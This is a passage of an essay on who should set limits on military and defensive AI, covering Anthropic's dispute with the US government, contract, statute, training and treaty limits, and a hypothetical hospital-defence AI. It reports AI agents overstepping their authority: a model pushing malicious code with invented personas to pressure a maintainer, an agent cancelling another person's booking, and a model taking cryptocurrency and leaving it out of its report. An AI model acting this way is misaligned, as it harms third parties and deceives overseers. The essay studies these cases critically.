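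The government also argued that a model that may refuse is unreliable in combat. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Even rare refusals can matter when a mission depends on many requests. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, the chance of at least one refusal in a mission that depends on 200 requests is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

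This is a good reason to test a model before relying on it in battle, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The argument also has little to do with the contract. Training a model to refuse certain requests can make it stop working during a battle even if the contract permits everything, but a clause forbidding mass surveillance cannot.

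### The company's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Manufacturers routinely make this kind of judgement, as when an aircraft maker sets a maximum load. The exception could lapse if the technology improved.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant, but until recently they could make little use of most of these records. If an analyst needed one hour to combine one person's records into a profile, profiling 300 million people would take 150,000 analysts a full year. With software, a small staff could do the same work. That would remove the practical obstacle without any vote in Congress,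 and every step might be lawful.

Until a court rules otherwise, "lawful" also means whatever the government's own lawyers think is lawful. Officials insisted for years that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was legal, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

Anthropic also argues that a supplier may decline to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company. The department could have accepted and let the contract end without limiting anyone's freedom to make military policy. The designation went much further, since it also affected what other companies could buy. Defenders of the designation reply that ending the contract would not have kept Claude out of products made by subcontractors. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover subcontractors too, and that the department had not explained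 why those rules were inadequate.

However, one company's refusal protects very few people if the military can get what it wants from a competitor. If every company refuses, they are together setting national policy, and the government's objection becomes much stronger. Anthropic's refusal probably did more by starting a public argument than by preventing any particular use.

The company could also afford to refuse. It told Lin that the measures might cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, yet in November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A start-up that sold mainly to the military would have found the same threat far harder to resist.

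### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allows the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said that it had kept limits much like Anthropic's, but the clause it published bars the models from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the company added a promise that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

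If the department rewrote its policy to let a drone choose human targets by itself, Anthropic's terms would still forbid using its model for this, while OpenAI's limit on weapons would loosen along with the policy. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

OpenAI's arrangement has one advantage, though. The company said it would run the models on its own cloud servers, keep control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. If it does, it may notice misuse that Anthropic, unable to see how an installed model was used, would have missed.

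Other companies accepted similar or looser terms. According to press reports, xAI agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems, and Google signed a contract for "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and the word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly.

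### Four places to set a limit

Limits can be written into a contract, but legislators can also pass them as statutes, developers can train them into the model, and states can agree on them in a treaty.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Who can check it | Who is left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | The buyer and the supplier together | The supplier, if it can see how the buyer uses the system | The people whom the system watches or attacks |
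| Statute | The legislature | Courts, regulators and the press | People under an exemption, and often foreigners |
| Training | The developer, or anyone else who can retrain the model | Anyone who can test the model, though only in part | Citizens, who have no vote on it |
| Treaty | The member states, each of which can usually withdraw | Other states, or inspectors if the treaty provides for them | States that do not join, and most individuals |

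### Statutes and their exemptions

If Congress prohibited the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, elected representatives would have set the limit. That would answer the government's main objection, which is that a company has usurped the decision. The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department can revise it again without asking Congress.

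Legislators tend to exempt the most powerful agencies from limits on AI. The EU's AI Act (2024) allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only with permission from a court or an independent authority. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. Its limits on police would therefore not apply to an intelligence service using the same software in the same square for national security.

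The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so if the service let the police use its software for ordinary investigations, the Act would cover that use. The exemption has a reasonable basis, since the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and lawmakers thought international law was better suited to war. Other law still applies, including the European human rights tests for bulk interception, but someone has to bring a case. The ruling on Britain's interception came eight years after Snowden's disclosures.

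The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. It requires states to ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it when protecting their national security interests, provided they still respect international law and democratic institutions. Each state decides how to regulate private companies, so two members could treat the same defence contractor differently.

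### Limits in the model's training

A limit trained into a model can work as soon as someone gives an order, whereas a contract or statute works only if people obey it or a court enforces it, and enforcement may take years. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as constitutional and criminal law, even when instructed to. They worry about "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their operator and indifferent to the law. A human henchman may refuse an order because he fears prison, but an AI agent has no such fear, so its obedience to the law has to be designed in.

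O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them any rights. They think the case for this is strongest when agents exercise government power in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse unlawful orders.

This proposal partly solves the problem of who decides which orders a military AI should refuse, because legislatures and courts have already decided many cases, but it does not settle the unclear ones. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions that allowed interrogators to use waterboarding. A model that deferred to government lawyers would have followed these opinions, which the department later withdrew. One that interpreted the law for itself might have refused, but it might also have refused a lawful order because it misread a treaty. Developers could apply the rule for soldiers to AI. Soldiers must refuse manifestly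 unlawful orders and may generally presume that the rest are lawful.

A law-following model would accept "all lawful uses" and refuse unlawful ones, so a government that means what it says in its contracts has little reason to object to one that does this reliably. But such a model would not address Anthropic's concern about surveillance, because if agencies may lawfully buy the records and combine them, it would help them do so.

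Anthropic's constitution for Claude goes beyond the law by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically required. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means such as elections or by fraud and coercion, whether courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument, including helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

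The two approaches would produce different results if a parliament legally authorised its security service to build a file on every journalist. A law-following model would help, unless the statute was unconstitutional. Claude might refuse because the files would weaken a check on the government. Many people would prefer Claude's answer, but a company would then be overriding an elected parliament through the way it trained its model, which is what the Department of War objected to.

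Developers can also change their minds. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Those policies covered customers and staff, but a company can revise the published rules for its models just as easily. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the public can't assume that a military version would refuse the same requests as a general-access one.

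Outsiders with access to a model can partly check its limits by testing it, for example by asking it to help plan a coup. But a model may behave differently in a real operation, and a few thousand test questions might miss a secret loyalty that only one phrase activates. People without access to a classified model cannot test it at all.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning creates a further problem for all limits of this kind. If the way a developer trains its model can make it a supply chain risk, whatever its motives, then training a model to refuse unlawful orders might also make the developer a risk. A court could rule that such a model is different because the military has no legitimate interest in unlawful orders. Until a court does so, a cautious supplier has a reason to sell the military a model that refuses as little as possible.

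### Agreements between states

Treaties can answer the objection that a careful country will lose to a careless one, because they bind rivals too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is an encouraging example. Almost every state has joined, international inspectors visit chemical plants, and by 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Members must also make the prohibited acts crimes under their own law, so the treaty reaches companies and individuals. However, Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

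AI is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, and states have agreed on much less. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may not lead to a binding treaty, and they do not cover surveillance. States generally regard surveillance of their own population as a domestic matter, so there are no comparable negotiations on surveillance, Anthropic's other exception.

EU lawmakers left military AI to international law, the Council of Europe excluded national defence from its AI rules, and the Geneva talks have yet to produce a rule, so none of the three has set limits on military AI in Europe. Someone watched by a military intelligence system in her own country can rely on her national constitution and on human rights courts, if she ever learns of the surveillance. Any limits the supplier wrote into its contract or trained into its model may also help her, although she had no say in them and probably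 cannot find out what they are.

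## Conflicts among the limits

Even when the right people have set the limits, obeying one can mean breaking another. Hospitals are a good test case because they are real targets and patients can die if a defence either fails or overreacts. Leong (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes Chinese Hacker Platforms That Targeted NASA And The Senate* that a Chinese state-sponsored group whose tools the FBI disabled in August had targeted major American hospital systems.

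### An AI that defends hospitals

Imagine a country with 200 hospitals, where a national health agency runs an AI that defends their computer networks. The main threat is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. The agency can choose between three versions of the AI:

- One can only warn a hospital's staff.
- Another can also block traffic and disconnect computers, but only inside the 150 hospitals that have agreed to this.
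- The most powerful can also enter machines elsewhere. These include the attackers' own computers and those of third parties whose machines the attackers have hijacked.

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a gang takes over a clerk's computer at a hospital that has agreed to blocking. The gang needs 40 minutes to reach the server that holds the patient records, and the technician on call needs an hour to log in. The gang sends its commands through a hijacked server in a dental practice, which it is also using to attack 29 other hospitals. Ten of those hospitals have not agreed to blocking.

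| Version | What happens that night | What a false alarm costs | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns only | The gang reaches the records 20 minutes before the technician logs in | The technician loses some sleep | Each hospital, by ignoring the warning |
| Blocks inside consenting hospitals | The gang gets no further than the clerk's computer, but the ten other hospitals remain exposed | A ward may lose its test results until someone reverses the block | Each hospital, by withdrawing its agreement |
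| Also enters other machines | The AI deletes the gang's program from the dental practice's server, and the attack stops everywhere until the gang finds another server | The AI may break a stranger's computer | Nobody, because the owner finds out afterwards |

The warning version is no better for privacy than the others, because all three have to examine the same traffic to notice the gang. Even if a hospital agrees to this, its staff and patients may not have. The versions do differ in how much power they have to interfere. By the five tests for domination, the blocking version does fairly well if hospitals can leave, override a block and complain to someone independent, but the version that enters strangers' machines gives their owners no way to leave.

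These safeguards also make protection harder. If a hospital leaves the scheme, an intruder could use its computers to reach its neighbours through a shared booking system. A gang that stole a manager's password could use the override switch to turn off the defence just before attacking. The agency could require someone to turn a physical key in the server room, which would stop a gang abroad but would also prevent a manager at home from reversing a mistaken block.

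### Entering other people's machines

The most powerful version has a real precedent, although people made the decisions in that case. In early 2021 hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that organisations use to run their own email servers. Microsoft believed the first group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers left behind "web shells", small programs that let them return and control the server. Microsoft announced the flaws and released fixes on 2 March, and the authorities publicised the danger. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of the month, according to the Justice Department (2021). According to an article on the legal site Just Security, the owners probably included small businesses, local governments and nonprofits. Many of them could not find the web shells.

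The FBI asked a judge in Texas for permission to remove the web shells itself. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021) includes the FBI's application, which set narrow terms:

- The FBI would have 14 days, starting on about 9 April.
- Agents would enter each server through the web shell, using its password. They would copy the web shell as evidence and then command the server to delete it.
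- They could not copy anything else or change how the server worked.
- They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on the code.
- They could wait up to 30 days before telling the owners, so that the hackers would not hear of the operation and change the web shells.

The operation removed one early group's web shells. It did not repair the flaws or look for other malicious software, so some owners may still have had intruders on their networks. The narrow terms protected the owners' privacy but limited how much the operation improved their security.

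This precedent gives little support for letting an AI enter machines on its own initiative. The operation began more than five weeks after Microsoft's announcement, so a judge had plenty of time to consider it. The agents had a list of specific files on specific servers, so nobody needed software to choose the targets.

Some lawyers thought that even this went too far. Joel Schwarz, a former privacy officer of the US National Counterterrorism Center, argued that the FBI had acted on a questionable legal basis. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, praises the results of this operation and later ones but objects to the use of search warrants, because the FBI was cleaning up victims' machines, not investigating suspects. A single judge heard only the government's side and had to decide whether there was probable cause, but not whether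 the operation might go wrong. Edgar warns that if a warrant can authorise the deletion of any code that prosecutors call illegal, the government could one day use one against file-sharing software, or against encrypted messaging if Congress restricted it.

Edgar accepts that voluntary measures have limits. In 2011 the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of American computers infected with a program called Coreflood, and the providers told their customers how to remove it. The number of infected machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, but no further. Edgar wants Congress to authorise remote clean-up, but only for hijacked devices and if the operation does not affect their normal functions or other data. Courts could take independent technical advice, and the government would have to report its mistakes to them.

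Such operations were once the exception but have become routine. Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network* (2026) lists operations in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the last of which removed malware from more than 4,000 American computers. In April 2026 the FBI changed the settings of hijacked home and office routers to shut out Russian military hackers because, an FBI official explained, warnings had not been enough. The Justice Department said owners could undo the changes with the reset button. In November the department removed a program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hijacked websites. Gootloader had enabled at least 44 ransomware attacks, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ*.

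A milder method is sometimes available. In August 2026 the government seized internet domains that the Chinese group's tools needed to work, which disabled the tools without anyone entering a victim's machine. On that Saturday night, the health agency could ask the dental practice's internet provider to cut off the server. The necessity test would require it to try this first.

### Agents that go beyond their authority

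The FBI's agents had a fixed list of servers. Evidence from 2026 suggests that an AI agent might not keep to such a list.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible within the rules, so the results don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

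Ordinary users have reported smaller cases. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place and could not undo the cancellation.

An OpenAI research model's failure is closer to the hospital example. The model needed cryptocurrency for a task on a test network, where coins have no real value. It found an account it could open with a publicly known recovery phrase, considered whether using the coins was ethical, and decided that the owner had effectively abandoned them. Its final report did not mention where the coins came from, and OpenAI found out only three months later. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports OpenAI's conclusion that a model may substitute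 its own estimate of the harm for the owner's consent. An AI that deleted a gang's program from a stranger's server without authority would make the same substitution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often AI agents exceed their authority. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents overstepped, and ran them with four models in several configurations. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate was similar whether the unauthorised act caused direct harm (17.9 per cent) or not (20.8 per cent), so a low rate of harmful acts would not prove that an agent respects its limits. The tasks copy known failures and deliberately leave the forbidden route open, which probably makes the rate higher than in everyday work.

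Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. Consulting may not be the cause, since more cautious agents might be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Users don't seem to think that agents ask too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 276 complaints that an agent had taken a consequential step without permission and 81 that it had asked needlessly.

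The health agency should therefore give its AI no passwords or network routes that lead outside the consenting hospitals, because it cannot rely on telling the AI to stay inside them. This works for the warning and blocking versions, but the most powerful version must be able to reach other people's machines.

### How the limits conflict

In the Saturday attack, requiring a technician's approval for every block would lead to harsher action later. At 2.01 a.m. the AI could disconnect one clerk's computer, but by 3 a.m. the technician might have to shut down the hospital's whole network.

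In March 2021 criminals got into the network of the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health services. According to a review by the accountancy firm PwC, antivirus software detected the attackers' tools on the first infected computer on 31 March, but its settings only let it report them. On 14 May the attackers released ransomware, and the health service switched off all its computer systems. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and recovery took about four months.

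The rule for when a system may act without approval can account for this if *L*, the loss from waiting, includes the damage from the harsher action. Suppose wrongly disconnecting the clerk's computer costs £200 and waiting would force a shutdown costing £2 million. The AI should then disconnect the computer if the chance of an attack is above 0.01 per cent. At that threshold it would disconnect computers on almost any suspicion, and the combined disruption could be worse than a shutdown, so the agency would also need to cap how many computers the AI may disconnect in an hour.

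Limiting what a defensive AI can monitor can also make its responses cruder. If the AI is not allowed to read messages, it might detect only that a computer is sending a lot of data to an unfamiliar address. It would then have to disconnect the computer, whereas a system that could read the traffic might stop a single file.

People also take blunt measures when they know too little about an attack. When the WannaCry ransomware hit England's National Health Service in May 2017, it infected at least 37 hospital and other trusts, according to the National Audit Office. Another 44 were disrupted without being infected. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. They needed better information about the attack, and that information did not have to include anyone's private messages.

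Separating networks can also reduce the harm from crude action, without more monitoring. If a hospital keeps its intensive care monitors on their own network, the AI can disconnect an office without affecting them.

Accountability requires records, and the records are a form of surveillance. If a hospital's defensive AI wrongly blocks a ward's connection, an inspector may want to know what data it had. A full log of the hospital's network traffic might show which nurse opened which patient's file, which doctor wrote to a trade union and who booked an appointment at the HIV clinic. Managers could use it to find out who was late, and the police could demand a copy. The FBI faced a small version of this problem in 2024, when it shut Russian hackers out of hijacked routers. According to the Justice Department, it temporarily collected routing information from the routers to detect attempts to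 undo its work, but did not collect the content of messages.

The agency could record only the AI's actions and the traffic that prompted them. This would protect nearly everyone's privacy, but the log would contain nothing about attacks the AI missed, which may be the failures that hurt patients most. Alternatively, it could keep everything for 30 days, encrypted so that only the inspector can open it, and then delete whatever the inspector does not need. A patient who discovered the harm six months later might find the evidence gone. Keeping the records longer would help that patient but prolong the privacy risk to everyone else.

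Human review reduces privacy here, as it does in message scanning, because a technician may have to read a patient's email to her psychiatrist.

Dividing control protects people from domination, but it can obscure who should be held responsible for a mistake. Suppose the agency sets the AI's threshold for disconnecting devices, a company trains the model, and each hospital lists the devices that the AI must never disconnect. The AI disconnects some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, and a patient dies. The company blames the agency for setting the threshold too low, the agency blames the hospital for leaving the pumps off its list, and the hospital blames the company for a model that failed to recognise a pump. All three may be partly right. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that a developer, an evaluator, a cloud provider and a user may all share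 one system, and argues for a common format in which they can report failures to one another.

Reports would help investigators, but the patient's family would still need someone to answer to them. The agency could let several bodies veto a decision but make one named officer responsible for explaining it. The law could also let the family claim full compensation from any of the three organisations, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Control would remain divided, but the family would not have to work out who did what.

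### Can a defender that obeys the law win?

Some writers on AI risk worry that legal limits will make defensive AI lose to hostile AI. A hostile AI can steal passwords, copy itself onto any machine it can break into and pay people with stolen money, while a defender that obeys the law needs permission from an owner or a court before it enters a machine. Adding more layers of defence may not help, because the attacker might need to succeed only once, for example by releasing an engineered virus. The law would also prevent a defender from stopping an AI that gained power without breaking any laws.

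The FBI's operation began 38 days after Microsoft's announcement, which shows how slow the law can be. A gang crippling two hospitals a day would have reached 76 in that time.

But most defence takes place on the defender's own machines and breaks no laws. A hospital, for example, can patch its software, separate its networks and keep offline copies of its records so it can recover without paying a ransom.

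Defenders also have help that criminals lack. They can ask internet providers to warn customers, as the FBI did with Coreflood, and software companies can send fixes to all their users. Courts can order domains seized, and police can arrest people.

A country could avoid much of the delay by keeping a specially trained judge on duty at night. If she could decide within six hours, a gang that was crippling two hospitals a day would probably cripple at most one more before she ruled.

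A defender that ignored the law might often hit the wrong target. The Chinese group that the FBI disrupted in August had routed its attacks through hijacked devices, some of them near its victims, so that the traffic seemed to come from elsewhere. An attacker could route an attack through a foreign hospital in the hope that the defender would disable the hospital.

These replies are less convincing when the machine is abroad. Edgar points out that when the FBI acted against a worldwide Chinese network of hijacked routers, it cleaned only the routers in the United States. If the dental practice were in a country that refused to help, the agency could block traffic from the practice's server, but the gang could switch to another server.

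The argument is strongest for a catastrophic attack that no lawful action could stop in time. But a legislature that foresees such a case can authorise a response in advance, and an AI that follows the law could then use it. This would be much safer than letting an AI decide for itself when the law no longer applies, especially given how agents behaved in 2026.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

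Suppose the country allows some action outside the hospitals. It is still Saturday night, the dental practice's owner isn't answering his phone, and his internet provider's office is closed. The country could settle the conflict between his rights and the hospitals' safety in four ways.

It could adopt absolute prohibitions, such as a rule that the AI must never enter a machine without its owner's consent. An attacker could not use a false emergency to talk the AI out of such a rule, and inspectors could easily check whether the AI had obeyed it. The main objection is that the AI would obey even when the result was disastrous, leaving the server alone even if the ten hospitals without blocking lost all their records and patients died. Absolute rules work better for acts that almost nothing could justify and that software can recognise reliably. The FBI's ban on copying anything except the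 web shells was such a rule, and a similar one could forbid the AI to take patient records out of a hospital.

Another method is to rank the limits, so that a higher one always overrides a lower one. The AI could put patients' lives first, then owners' consent, then privacy. This gives a clear answer in seconds, and here the AI would enter the server. The main objection is that a strict ranking lets a tiny gain at the top outweigh any loss lower down. With lives first, the agency could read every employee's private messages for years if this reduced the risk to one patient by one in a million. Williamson's robots put protection above obedience in much the same way. If the country put consent first, the ranking would give the same result as the absolute prohibition. A ranking is therefore safest for choices within narrow bounds, such as which of two computers in a consenting hospital to disconnect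 first.

Balancing case by case avoids these extremes. Someone would weigh the danger to the hospitals against the intrusion on the dentist, ask whether a milder measure would work and decide whether the harm is proportionate. A judge would probably allow the AI to delete one program and nothing else. The main objection is that whoever does the weighing can reach almost any result by changing the estimates. Balancing also makes decisions hard to predict. The OpenAI model that spent somebody else's cryptocurrency had balanced the considerations too, and its reasoning favoured the option that let it finish its task. The agency should therefore leave balancing to a person who has no stake in the result and enough time to think. A search warrant does not guarantee this, because according to Edgar the judge considers only probable cause.

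The fourth way is to grant emergency powers that expire. A court could let the AI enter machines that are taking part in the attack, for 72 hours and under the conditions Edgar suggests. The AI could then clean the dentist's server, and the agency would have to tell him on Monday. The main objection is that temporary powers tend to last. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015 and extended it six times over nearly two years. Before it ended, parliament put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Even if powers expire on time, similar ones can be granted again. The FBI's 2021 warrant lasted 14 days, but new operations followed in later years, each with its own authorisation.

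The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each extension of an emergency should need a larger legislative majority, rising to 80 per cent. A small minority could then end an emergency that only the government's supporters still believed in. This works for a law that grants powers for months, but a legislature cannot vote on every attack. For the hospitals, an independent body could count how often the agency asks for the power. If the agency asks every week, the situation is no longer an emergency, and the legislature should decide whether to grant a permanent power of this kind.

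The AI's access also has to end when the order expires. If the AI still has the passwords and network access after 72 hours, only its obedience keeps it out of other people's computers. The court could instead issue a digital key that works only for the listed machines and stops working when the order ends. On a Saturday night, the AI would probably draw up that list, and a person should check each entry before the key works. If the list has 5,000 machines, she will not finish before morning, and she will have to either approve machines she has not checked or leave some of the gang's servers running.
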